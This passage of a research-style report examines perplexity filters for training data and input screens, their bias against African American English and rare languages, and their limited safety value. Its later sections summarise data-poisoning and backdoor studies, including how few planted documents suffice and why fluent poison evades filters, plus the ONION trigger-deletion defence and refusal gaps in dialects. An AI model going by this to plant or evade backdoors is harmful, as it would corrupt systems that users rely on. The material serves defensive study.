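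Language also affects a judge's preferences independently of perplexity. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a judge's preferences correlated with differences in log-perplexity at −0.3 to −0.4, far more strongly than the retrievers' did. Yet at the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer if the alternative was in Chinese. Equalising perplexity would therefore not make such a judge neutral between languages.

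Results for dialects are less consistent. Yang tested reward models, which score answers during the later stages of training. The models gave higher scores to isolated tokens found only in African American English than to tokens found only in standard English, but they penalised dialect in complete reasoning problems, by amounts that varied with the task and the model.

### What happens when models train on model output?

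Model collapse is the usual name for the damage that can result when models train on earlier models' output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They used it to generate a replacement for the whole dataset, trained the next model on that replacement, and repeated the process for nine generations.

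Later models generated more and more text that was highly predictable under the first model, along with a small amount that the first model would almost never have generated. A filter that dropped high-perplexity text would catch some of these strange passages but keep the predictable text that was displacing everything else. This is an inference, because the experiment didn't filter by perplexity between generations. The generation method also exaggerated the shift toward predictable text, because it searched for highly probable sequences.

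When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse did not occur if model output was added to the real text instead of replacing it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that accumulation is the realistic case, because people don't delete existing web text after training a model. They count eight definitions of model collapse in the literature and consider a catastrophic rise in error unlikely.

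Their reassurance mostly concerns average error, which can hide what happens to a small language variety. If a model's perplexity doubled on a variety that makes up 0.1% of the test text, its overall perplexity would rise by only 0.07%. Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose some rare kinds of text, though they can't say how much or how quickly, and they note that the harm often falls on particular groups. In *Position*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) object to training on model output mainly on the grounds that it disproportionately affects marginalised communities and those with little text in their languages.

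Chance alone is unlikely to remove a dialect from a large corpus. If a dialect makes up a share q of the corpus, a random sample of M documents misses it completely with probability (1 − q)ᴹ. At the 0.07% share estimated for AAE in C4, a sample of 1,000 documents would miss it about half the time, but a sample of 10,000 would miss it less than once in 1,000 tries. A model's consistent preference for another dialect is more dangerous. For example, most of the models tested on AAE openings chose a standard English continuation, and text written that way would reduce AAE's share no matter how large the sample.

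The experiments also follow one model at a time, but the web contains text from thousands of models. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues that variety among models reduces this collapse. Variety would help less with preferences that the models share.

A developer could instead try to remove machine-written text, as *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) proposes for corpora of unknown origin. But many detectors flag text with low perplexity, so they can remove the same text that a filter favoring low perplexity would keep. They could also remove human writing like the misclassified TOEFL essays.

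### How much depends on the choice of model

Some filtering decisions also depend arbitrarily on the choice of reference model. Suppose two models' log-perplexity scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9, and each model's filter keeps the half of the texts with the lowest scores. The filters would disagree on about 14% of the texts, or about 25% if the correlation were 0.7.

Marion and colleagues compared seven reference models that differed in size, training text and length of training. The reference model's size made little difference when they kept the lowest-perplexity text, which gave poor results whichever model did the scoring. Size made more difference when they kept text from the middle or high range. They compared the models trained on each selection but didn't measure how much the selections overlapped, so their results don't show how often the choice of reference model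 changed whether a page was kept.

In some projects, the disagreement between models is intentional. In *SynthCoder*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained two existing models, Seed-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, to fill in missing code. They scored the training examples separately with each model and dropped the lowest and highest 5%, which produced a different corpus for each model family. They reasoned that a model has already learned the examples it predicts most easily, and that the hardest ones are more likely to contain errors. One model's scores would therefore be a poor guide to what the other still needs to learn.

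Changing the scoring model is less likely to help a dialect, because African American English (AAE) had higher perplexity in all three model families that Yang tested. Two filters might differ on many pages and still both remove a disproportionate amount of AAE.

### Are the same people filtered out and flagged?

If a training filter removes a person's writing, that person could also be more likely to trigger an input screen. This is an inference, since no published study seems to have tested a filter and a screen on the same writers.

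If developers filtered a dialect out of a model's training text, the model would predict that dialect less well and might then flag the people who use it. This direct effect requires the model to screen its own inputs. Jain and colleagues' screen used the protected model's own probabilities, but NVIDIA's rules use GPT-2-large, whose scores don't change when another developer filters a new corpus. If a training filter and a screen that uses a separate model both rejected the same dialect, it would be because both reference models learned from text that contained little of it.

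Even then, most texts that the training filter discarded would pass the input screen, because a training filter is usually much stricter. In the earlier illustration, a training filter discarded 76% of dialect texts and an input screen flagged 1.3%. If both used the same scores, the filter would discard every dialect text that the screen flagged, but those would make up less than 2% of the dialect texts it discarded.

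Training filters and input screens also react to different things. Input screens often flag code, which is plentiful in many training corpora. The Wikipedia perplexity filter in *AboutMe* removed many shop pages, which few people would send to a chatbot. Speakers of African American English are among the groups more likely to have both their web pages removed and their messages wrongly flagged. To test this, researchers could collect web pages and chat messages from the same people, run a training filter on the pages and an input screen on the messages, and check whether the people who lose more pages also get more false alarms.

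## Can a filter depend less on one model?

A filter can depend less on one model by comparing scores from two models, combining results from dozens, or using word frequencies instead of a neural model. In small experiments, some of these methods have produced slightly better language models than perplexity filters have. These methods still need a standard of good or normal text, which may come from a target corpus, a benchmark or the corpus being filtered. None of the papers that propose them tests how they affect text written in dialects.

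### Subtracting a second model's score

Moore and Lewis (2010), in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*, wanted to find sentences resembling European Parliament proceedings in a news collection about 70 times larger. They trained one n-gram model on the proceedings (the target) and another on a random sample of the news (the pool), then scored each news sentence s by the difference:

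score(s) = H_target(s) − H_pool(s)

H is the logarithm of the sentence's perplexity, calculated per word. A low score means the target model predicts the sentence well compared with the pool model.

The justification comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose the news collection contains a hidden subset that is just like the proceedings. The probability that a sentence belongs to this subset is proportional to its probability under the target model divided by its probability under the pool model. Moore and Lewis also average the log-probabilities over words, because the raw difference depends heavily on sentence length and would select mostly very short sentences.

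They trained a new model on each selection and tested it on later proceedings.

| News sentences kept | Share of the news text | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 135 |
| Lowest perplexity under the target model | 36% | 124 |
| Lowest difference between the two models | Under 7% | 101 |

The subtraction works because a text's inherent difficulty is the same for both models, so it cancels and leaves only their mismatch factors. In the earlier example, a Wikipedia model gave forum posts and contracts the same perplexity, with mismatch factors of 3 and 9. If a general web model had factors of 1.5 and 3 for them, the ratios between the two models' factors would be 2 and 3, and the filter would favour the forum posts.

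Subtraction cancels the penalty for a rare word if both models assign the word the same probability, as with a surname that has a probability of one in a million under each. But if "finna" has a probability of one in ten million under a Wikipedia model and one in a million under a web model, a factor of 10 remains. Subtraction therefore helps a dialect most when the second model predicts it as poorly as the first, and leaves most of the penalty in place when the second model predicts it well.

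Even a small remaining penalty can matter, because the difference between two similar models' scores varies less across texts than either score does. Suppose a dialect text has 3 times the perplexity of its standard version under the target model and 2.5 times under the pool model, which leaves a ratio of 1.2. If both log-perplexities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.45. A filter that uses this ratio and discards a third of standard texts would discard 49% of dialect texts, compared with 75% if it used the target model alone.

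*Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data* (Axelrod, 2017) describes other limits of the method. If the target and the pool are alike, every sentence scores about zero, so the scores don't give a useful ranking. The selected sentences also may not cover the whole target. For example, if 5% of the target were in AAE, the filter could choose only sentences that resemble the other 95%.

Axelrod's alternative adds one sentence at a time, choosing the one that most improves a simple word-frequency model of the target. A word that is common in the target counts heavily while it is missing from the selection, and less once it has been added. This should bring in some AAE vocabulary, but only if the target contains it.

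### A model of good text and a model of bad text

*Rethinking KenLM* applies subtraction to web filtering. Its researchers trained a "good" n-gram model on scientific papers and textbook-style material, and a "bad" one on a million tweets and about 776,000 spam messages. They put both perplexities on a common scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, then combined them:

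score = 0.7 × good-model perplexity − 0.3 × bad-model perplexity

A page gets a low score if the good model predicts it well and the bad one predicts it poorly. Moore and Lewis's score subtracts the logarithms of perplexities, but this one subtracts the perplexities themselves, so a text's inherent difficulty doesn't cancel exactly.

The researchers scored 211 million web pages and kept the 30% with the lowest scores. A separate classifier had rated some of the pages as educational, and the researchers counted how many of these they had kept.

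| Filter | Educational pages kept |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia model | 55.3% |
| Good model | 70.6% |
| fastText classifier trained on the same good and bad text | 74.6% |
| Good and bad models together | 81.9% |

Replacing Wikipedia with better-suited training text gained 15 percentage points, while adding the bad model gained 11. Using two models raised the estimated computing cost for the whole collection from $1.42 to $2.50.

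The second model probably worsens the bias against informal writing. A page written like a tweet is likely to have high perplexity under the good model and low perplexity under the bad one, and the filter penalizes both. The researchers intended to penalize such writing, since they list informal communication alongside spam as unwanted. For example, only the combined filter removed a chatty anecdote that includes "That girl is funny!"

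The tweets added little in this test. With a bad model trained only on spam, the filter still kept 80.6% of the educational pages, so a developer could leave out the tweets and lose 1.3 percentage points. The researchers did not train a language model on the filtered text, so the effect of either version on a finished model is unknown.

### Two sizes of the same model

*ScalingFilter* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares a small and a large model trained on the same text. It divides a page's perplexity under the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 by its perplexity under the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, and keeps the pages with the highest ratios. On these pages, the larger model improves most on the smaller one.

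Li and colleagues start from scaling laws that include both a model's size and its amount of training data. An earlier study had found that when training data is better, it is worth putting more of a computing budget into model size. Li and colleagues infer that, as models grow, loss should fall faster on good text than on poor text. When they checked four collections, loss did fall faster on Wikipedia, books and selected web pages than on unfiltered Common Crawl.

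They then trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 25 billion tokens from Common Crawl, with each filter keeping 70% of the pages. The diversity score uses an embedding model to measure how varied the pages' meanings are.

| Filter | Average accuracy | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 48.18 | 52.50 |
| Middle perplexity | 50.15 | 50.03 |
| Quality classifier | 50.65 | 53.99 |
| Importance resampling | 50.54 | 56.25 |
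| ScalingFilter | 51.27 | 54.73 |

Importance resampling is close to Moore and Lewis's method. It compares how probable a page's words and word pairs are in a target collection and in the pool. For its score in the table, the target was web pages that Reddit users had linked to. With Wikipedia as the target, its accuracy was 48.18, the same as with random selection.

ScalingFilter needs no target collection, but it still depends on which models it uses. Its accuracy fell to 50.30 when both models were trained on unfiltered Common Crawl, and to 49.99 when the smaller model had 335 million parameters instead of 124 million. These drops are about as large as its 1.12-point advantage over perplexity filtering.

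This ratio may treat AAE more evenly than perplexity does. In DeepMind's Gopher family, perplexity fell at about the same rate with model size for AAE and white-aligned tweets. If the same is true of the two GPT-2 models, both kinds of tweet would get similar ratios despite their different perplexities. Li and colleagues didn't test this, and they warn that their method may miss racial, class and gender bias. Their diversity score would not be enough to test it either, because an AAE sentence and its standard English translation have the same meaning and could get similar embeddings.

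### Ninety models and a benchmark

Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, use 90 public models to choose text. They measured each model's loss on pages from 9,841 websites and looked for sites where the models with the lowest loss also did best on a chosen benchmark. Each site gets a score:

γ = sum over pairs of models of sign(y₁ − y₂) × (rank₁ − rank₂)

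Here y is a model's error on the benchmark, and the model's rank is its position when the models are ordered by loss on that site. With three models and each pair counted once, a site scores 4 if its losses order the models as the benchmark does, and −4 if they order them in reverse. The method takes all the text from the highest-scoring site, then the next, until it has enough. Thrush and colleagues usually add a fastText classifier, trained to recognise the selected sites, to choose individual pages.

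Because γ uses only ranks, it does not penalise a site for having high perplexity under every model. This removes the direct penalty that a perplexity filter imposes on dialect text.

In the first tests, with 160-million-parameter models and eight benchmarks, the method did about as well as the best classifier from DataComp-LM with a suitable language filter. Thrush and colleagues then announced a larger experiment in advance, committing themselves to report even bad results. With models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and a raw web pool, their method beat that classifier, and its advantage grew with model size. It did not help on a pool that developers had already filtered heavily, where nearly all sites had similar correlations with the benchmark scores.

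The benchmark now defines what counts as good text. The table shows how the choice of benchmark affected the languages in the selected text. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from a novel.

| Benchmark used to select text | English | German | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original pool) | 63.2% | 10.5% | 6.0% |
| ARC Easy, science questions in English | 99.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
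| LAMBADA in English | 98.6% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| LAMBADA in German | 59.2% | 15.0% | 6.5% |
| LAMBADA in Italian | 58.4% | 15.0% | 6.5% |

Italian disappeared from the selection whenever the benchmark was in English. With an Italian benchmark, its share rose only slightly above the original, because the pool contained little Italian and the method uses each page only once. Thrush and colleagues calculate that Italian would make up 24% of the selection if the pool were five times larger.

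The filter can keep text that appears in no benchmark if models' losses on that text correlate with their benchmark scores. For English LAMBADA, three of the ten highest-scoring sites are personal blogs on Blogspot. For ARC Easy, the top ten include a children's hospital and several opticians. The filter evidently favours a different register for LAMBADA, which is based on fiction, than for ARC Easy, which is based on school science.

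The method's effect on AAE is harder to predict. Models that are better at standard English tend to be better at AAE too, so AAE pages might have fairly high correlations. But the method keeps only the highest-ranked pages, and a large number of standard English pages with slightly higher correlations could fill those places. Adding an AAE benchmark might change little. If the same models did best in both dialects, both benchmarks would select nearly the same pages. An Italian benchmark works better because some models have learned much more Italian than others of similar general ability.

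Later work ties selection to benchmarks even more closely. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores each document by its expected contribution to benchmark performance, on the grounds that ranking documents requires a clearly defined target.

### Token frequencies instead of a neural model

*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* proposes a filter based only on token counts. It calculates how often each token occurs in the corpus, then computes the average log-frequency of each document's tokens and the standard deviation of their frequencies. It discards documents far from the corpus median on either measure.

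The idea is that ordinary prose mixes very common words such as "the" and "is" with rarer words such as "president" in fairly steady proportions, while a page of line breaks or a list of nouns does not. The filter can't detect nonsense with a normal mix of words, because it ignores word order.

The researchers filtered 6 billion tokens from Dolma in about 15 minutes on CPUs, while perplexity filtering took 216 GPU-hours, about three-quarters of them spent training a neural reference model. CCNet-style n-gram models would narrow the gap considerably.

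They used each filter to keep half of the text, trained models on the text it kept, and reported average scores over 20 benchmarks, rescaled so that guessing scores 0.

| Filter | 1.5B model | 137M model | Symbolic tasks, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond Dolma's own | 5.78 | 4.96 | 13.22 |
| fastText classifier | 7.09 | 5.39 | 11.93 |
| Middle perplexity | 8.22 | 5.26 | 7.91 |
| Token frequency | 9.20 | 6.65 | 11.13 |

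Filtering by token frequency did better than filtering by perplexity at both model sizes, and it reduced the models' ability to solve symbolic problems much less. All the scores are low because the models trained on only about 6 billion tokens. The result also depends on the tokenizer. With the T5 tokenizer instead of GPT-2's, the 1.5B model scored 8.11 with token-frequency filtering, slightly below its score with perplexity filtering.

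Filtering by frequency has some of the same bias against rare varieties. The researchers mixed Chinese or Turkish text into English and measured how much of the added text fell among the most extreme 10% of documents by average log-frequency. Without bias, about 10% of it would. When the added text was 1% of the size of the English text, nearly all of the Chinese and 50% of the Turkish counted as extreme. When it was 20% of the size, the share counted as extreme was close to 10% for Chinese but still 20% for Turkish.

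The researchers present this as an advantage, because a model can't learn a language from a few examples. But a developer who wants to keep a rare language would have to override the filter. Recalculating frequencies from the surviving text would make the language look even rarer, as in the previous section's circularity argument.

AAE is even rarer in web corpora than the Chinese was in this test, but it shares most of its tokens with standard English, so the bias should be much smaller. The phrase "he be running" contains only common words, and their order doesn't affect the score. Leaving out a common word can change the score, however. If "she", "is", "at" and "work" made up 0.3%, 1%, 0.5% and 0.05% of the corpus, dropping "is" would lower the phrase's typical (geometric mean) frequency by a third. Unusual spellings could also matter. In one test, the researchers inserted invented words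 made of very rare tokens into typical 512-token documents. Six such words moved no document out of the middle half of the ranking, but nine moved a third of them out. A short message could reach the same proportion of rare tokens with a single unusual spelling, though many dialect spellings split into common tokens.

A developer can reduce the bias by changing the text used for counting. When the researchers counted tokens in an equal mix of Dolma and computer code, then filtered Dolma as before, the symbolic score rose from 11.13 to 12.22 and the average from 9.20 to 9.48. A developer could do the same with AAE, though nobody seems to have tried it. This would require a collection of AAE text but no dialect label for each page.

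### Quality classifiers and Wikipedia style

A quality classifier outperformed perplexity filtering in the DataComp-LM comparison, but classifiers have biases too. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested three classifiers that score pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, including the one used to filter FineWeb-Edu, a popular corpus. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, instructing it to keep the information and change only the presentation.

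| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten | Pages that newly passed a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The figure for FineWeb-Edu is about 7%, according to the paper's abstract. Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas tested. Some of the increase may be deserved, because rewriting can tidy up a badly extracted page, and the language model may have added or changed information despite its instructions. The results still suggest that style affects the scores, which puts people who don't write like an encyclopedia at a disadvantage. They also weaken the test of the good and bad KenLM models, because that test used educational scores of this kind as the correct answers.

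These classifiers also depend on a single model, since they learn from scores that a large language model assigned. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked master's students to score 100 documents using the same instructions. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B, the labelling model. This gap may not apply to its labels in general, because the sample consisted of documents whose scores had changed most after rewriting and was balanced across the labelling model's scores. High scores are rare on the web, so the balanced sample overrepresented them, and they are the most likely to be overestimates.

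Other classifiers learn the format of their examples. In the token-frequency filter paper, a classifier trained with question-and-answer text as "good" and ordinary web pages as "bad" gave a well-written news article a 0% probability of being good. The researchers suggest it had learned to treat news style as a sign of bad text.

### Separate thresholds for each dialect or register

A developer could keep an ordinary perplexity model and give each variety its own threshold, as CCNet does for languages. If the filter discarded the highest-scoring third of each group, it would remove a third of the AAE texts, not the 76% in the earlier illustration. As with languages, this would not improve the ranking within each group.

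This requires reliable labels, and the AAE speakers' check of C4 documents showed that web text in AAE doesn't have them. Suppose, in line with that check, that 30% of the labelled group is AAE, with 3.13 times the perplexity of standard English, and the rest is keyword lists, with 7.4 times. With the same bell curves as before, a separate threshold that discards a third of the group would discard only 14% of the AAE, but it would also discard only 42% of the lists, compared with 94% under the shared threshold.

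Thresholds by register are more practical, because developers can often tell a page's register from its source. They can identify forums, lyrics sites and court records by their web addresses, without guessing anything about the writers. Gouvert and colleagues already set separate thresholds for theses, newspapers and scientific papers.

Separate thresholds for each dialect are harder to justify for input screens. The developer would have to infer a user's dialect from a short message, which could amount to guessing the user's race. Attackers could also imitate a dialect to get a looser threshold. Setting each threshold would require many harmless messages in that dialect. At a false positive rate of 0.04%, only about seven of the 17,479 AAE tweets in the collection described earlier would exceed the threshold, too few to set it precisely.

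## Do perplexity filters make models safer?

Perplexity filters probably make models only a little safer. Input screens can catch unreadable adversarial suffixes, but there is little evidence that training filters keep out harmful text or documents planted to corrupt a model, both of which can be fluent. Filters might make models less safe for people who write in dialects the filters remove. Models refuse fewer harmful requests in some languages with little training text, but no study seems to have shown the same for dialects of English or traced the problem to a filter.

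### A model trained on harmful text

A perplexity filter trained on Wikipedia would catch some harmful text, such as abusive posts full of slang, but it could miss a well-edited racist essay.

In *Perplexed by Quality*, Jansen, Tong and colleagues (2022) reversed the design. They trained a KenLM model on 23,702 English pages tagged as adult content in the web corpus OSCAR. Pages with low perplexity under this model resembled harmful text, so they flagged pages whose perplexity fell below a threshold. The table compares this filter with their classifiers. F1 accounts for both missed pages and false positives, and a perfect score is 100%.

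| Method | F1 on its own test set | Share of 1 GB of OSCAR flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, trained on tweets | 91% | 78.7% |
| fastText, trained on tweets | 89% | 74.8% |
| fastText, trained on adult pages and clean text | 91% | 65.4% |
| Perplexity below 13.51 | 99% | 1.01% |

The classifiers did well on their test sets but flagged most of the web, which can't be right. The perplexity filter flagged a much more plausible 1%. It took about 50 seconds, while DistilBERT took six and a half hours.

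However, the score of 99% overstates how well the filter works. The clean test texts came from sources such as Wikipedia, video subtitles and company emails, so the test did not measure how well the filter distinguishes adult web pages from ordinary ones. The adult test pages were also unusually easy to recognise. Most had a perplexity below 4.22, whereas the best n-gram model in the *Wall Street Journal* example had a perplexity of 109 on new text from the same newspaper, so many of the test pages were probably near-copies of training pages.

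A harder test used two files from OSCAR, only one of which had supplied training pages.

| | File used in training | New file |
|---|---|---|
| Pages already tagged as adult | 28 | 31 |
| Tagged pages the filter flagged | 28 | 4 |
| Untagged pages the filter flagged | 1,187 | 1,225 |

On the new file, the filter missed 27 of the 31 tagged pages. Jansen and colleagues' table swaps the names of the two kinds of error, but their discussion makes clear which is which. They suggest that the filter had learned only the kinds of adult content in its training files, and that training on every tagged page might help.

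The paper counts the 1,225 untagged pages as newly discovered harmful text but doesn't report checking them. Some may be harmless but repetitive, since repetition also lowers perplexity. Subtracting the score of a second model trained on ordinary web pages, as Moore and Lewis did for another purpose, should remove some of these false positives.

### How developers filter for safety

Developers who filter training data for safety usually look for particular words, sources or topics. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes the usual practice as simple rules that remove a small amount of text, such as pages that come from certain web addresses or contain explicit profanity. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filtering out sexual content and sensitive personal data.

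O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested a more ambitious filter, meant to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. It first checks each document for terms from a block list and accepts any with fewer than two. This step clears more than 90% of documents with very little computation. In the two-stage version, a classifier trained partly on expert-labelled examples then screens the rest. The stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the pretraining corpus.

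O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered text. These models had much less knowledge of the targeted biology but no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training, more than ten times what models protected by other methods could withstand. However, the models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

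Perplexity is poorly suited to identifying dangerous text. A paper on making a virus more infectious and a paper on treating the same infection use much of the same vocabulary, so a model trained on dangerous papers would probably assign low perplexity to both. A classifier can learn the difference from labelled examples, but good labels are scarce, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls getting them at scale a critical challenge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) adds that unwanted text often appears inside otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents also removes good text.

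### How few planted documents are enough

Poisoning means planting documents in training data to change how a model behaves. Often the aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary tests can miss it because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many planted documents it takes to poison a model (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger. They measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output.

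The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13B model's training tokens. A larger corpus therefore doesn't protect a model by diluting the planted text.

The evidence is mixed on whether 250 documents would corrupt a finished assistant. In a smaller test by Souly and colleagues, backdoors planted during pretraining did not survive later fine-tuning, but *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that gibberish-type attacks did persist.

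Souly and colleagues did not test a data filter, but a perplexity filter would probably have caught many of their documents, because these contained long stretches of gibberish. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* also says that perplexity filters may detect such attacks, depending on the context and the source.

Even an imperfect filter could help. If it removed 60% of the 250 documents, 100 would remain, which was too few for the attack to work in these experiments. But this protection works only if the planted text looks unusual and the attacker can't plant more documents to make up for the losses.

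### Would a perplexity filter catch fluent poison?

The most direct test of a perplexity filter on planted text found only a small effect. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran several filters on 445 film reviews, each with a rare word added as a trigger, and on the clean originals. The perplexity filter removed 3.4 percentage points more of the poisoned reviews than of the originals, or about 15 more reviews. A single odd word has little effect on a review's average perplexity. The three text pipelines they reproduced, which don't use perplexity, removed the same share of poisoned reviews as of originals.

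Zhang and colleagues also collected text from Poison Fountain, a service that website owners use to feed faulty text to AI companies' crawlers. They checked 158 of its text documents by hand and found errors such as invented facts or broken logic in 70%. Poison Fountain's text had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for the carefully filtered corpus FineWeb, so a filter that favours low perplexity would rank much of it above real web pages. One document contained a phrase with scrambled word order, but this didn't raise the document's perplexity enough for it to fail the filter.

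Quality classifiers did no better. The one used to build FineWeb-Edu gave the faulty text a slightly higher average score than it gave FineWeb. Nobody trained a model on this text for the study, so its effect on a model's behaviour is unknown.

Studies of fine-tuning, where developers train a finished model further on example answers, give similar results:

- In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a threshold that caught 15% of the poisoned examples also removed 18% of the clean ones, which is slightly worse than removing examples at random.
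- In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), biased answers had an average perplexity of 7.8, while harmless answers averaged 14.1.
- *PoisonedParrot* (2025) reports that removing most of the poison by perplexity would also remove most of the clean text.

*Winter Soldier* (2025) is more optimistic. A quality classifier marked all of its planted text as low quality, and the paper says a perplexity filter could remove the text too. It reports an average perplexity of 8.6 for the planted text, but that alone can't support the claim. This average is lower than the one for harmless answers in *Cascading Adversarial Bias*, though the two aren't directly comparable because the studies used different models.

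Attackers can also plant text in pages that other people wrote. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated this by replacing real comments in archived web pages with planted ones. Filtering with rules, a language detector and a quality classifier kept 5.5% of the pages with planted comments, compared with 7.2% of those with ordinary comments. They didn't test a perplexity filter, but a short, fluent comment would barely change a whole page's perplexity.

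A perplexity filter offers some protection against poison that looks like gibberish but very little against poison that reads well. Developers would need other methods to catch well-written poison, such as checking where text came from or whether its claims are true.

### Deleting suspicious words

A developer can also use perplexity after training, to stop a trigger from reaching a model that may already have a backdoor. Fanchao Qi and colleagues proposed the best-known method, ONION, in 2021. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) explains its idea, which is that inserting a meaningless word into a sentence makes its perplexity much higher. ONION deletes each word in turn, scores what is left with GPT-2, and gives the word a suspicion score:

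suspicion = perplexity of the whole message − perplexity without the word

It then removes every word whose suspicion score is above a threshold and passes the rest of the message to the model.

For example, suppose a message has nine ordinary words with an average negative log-probability of 3, and one out-of-place word whose negative log-probability is 12. If deleting a word doesn't change the probabilities of the others, the scores are as follows.

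| Text scored | Perplexity | Suspicion score of the deleted word |
|---|---|---|
| Whole message | 49 | |
| Without the out-of-place word | 20 | 29 |
| Without one ordinary word | 55 | −5 |

The method avoids some of the weakness of whole-message scores because it compares a message with a nearly identical version of itself. But its results still depend on length. With 100 ordinary words instead of nine, the out-of-place word's suspicion score would be only about 2, so one threshold can't suit both short and long messages. The method also takes more computation, since a 300-word message needs 301 scores instead of one.

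According to *MSDT* (2022), a paper on a related defence, ONION's threshold lies between −100 and 0. At a threshold of −10, ONION would delete the ordinary word in the example too. Surnames, technical terms and dialect words would be at greater risk. Deleting "finna" from "he finna leave" would remove the reference to the future. Deleting a word is milder than blocking the message, but the user might not know why the answer was wrong. Souly and colleagues also warn that such defences can cause false positives, because real text contains many anomalies.

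ONION works only if the trigger is an odd word. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) found it much less effective against triggers based on a sentence's structure, which have no single word to remove.

### Could removing a dialect weaken protection?

Wrongly removing dialect text is unfair to the dialect's speakers, and it may also make the model less safe. With less of the dialect to learn from, the model would understand it less well, and safety training, which is mostly in standard English, would carry over to it less reliably. The model might then comply with more harmful requests in the dialect, or fail to notice that a speaker needs help.

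Training filters probably remove a disproportionate amount of African American English (AAE), and models solve fewer problems written in it, but no experiment has shown that the filtering causes the weaker performance. Any claim that the filtering also affects safety needs separate evidence, because a model can be worse at mathematics in a dialect and still refuse the same requests.

### Refusals and harm detectors in dialects of English

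Haq and Saldías (2026) report in *Dialect vs Demographics* that models refuse less when a user writes in a dialect, which they call a "dialect jailbreak". They asked two models to complete sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. One model, Qwen-3-VL-8B, never refused. The table shows how often the other, Gemma-3-12B, evaded the task, for example by asking for the full prompt.

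| Instruction | Evasive answers, out of about 2,200 |
|---|---|
| Standard English, no stated identity | 95 (4.3%) |
| AAE, no stated identity | 116 (5.3%) |
| Singaporean English, no stated identity | 16 (0.7%) |
| Standard English, user says he is Black | 630 (29%) |

The large drop for AAE appears only when it is compared with users who stated their race. Compared with plain standard English, AAE led to slightly more evasive answers. Singaporean English led to fewer, but this is weak evidence about safety. Of the 1,743 answers that Haq and Saldías counted as refusals across all conditions, only 38 cited a policy or said outright that the model couldn't help. The sentences also came from an encyclopedia, and only the instruction was in dialect.

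*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found a similarly small difference in one part of its tests. Llama 3.1 8B refused 42% of AAE prompts and 39% of standard English ones, usually with an objection to judging or profiling a person. Two other models refused almost nothing in either dialect. Neither study suggests that models refuse AAE prompts less often than standard English ones, but neither compared refusals of clearly harmful requests.

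Haq and Saldías cite earlier work on a different problem, in which detectors of harmful content disproportionately flagged AAE, partly because of its grammar and word choice. These extra mistakes are false alarms rather than missed harm.

The best evidence of missed harm may come from *Lost in Localization* (2025), which tested commercial safety filters on Singaporean English. Amazon's filter had an F1 score of 71 for hateful text but only 27 for text about self-harm. F1 counts both missed cases and false alarms, so the low score doesn't show which was more common. If the filter mostly missed text about self-harm, a service that relies on it could fail to notice that a user is in danger. The score also doesn't show that dialect is the cause, because the filter might do just as badly on standard English.

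Safety training could also work less well in a dialect, because it often relies on reward models. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models were about 4% less accurate on AAE, according to Haq and Saldías's summary. Reward models could have this problem even if no filter had removed any AAE from the pretraining data. Yang concludes that dialect gaps arise at every stage of building a model, and that fixing one stage doesn't close them.

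### Refusals in other languages

The evidence that models are less well protected is much stronger for languages that are rare in training data. *LSR* (2026) gave models matched harmful requests in English and four West African languages. The models refused about 90% of the requests in English but 35% to 55% in the other languages. *AfriGuard* (2026) found that models generally refused unsafe prompts less often in ten African languages than in English translation.

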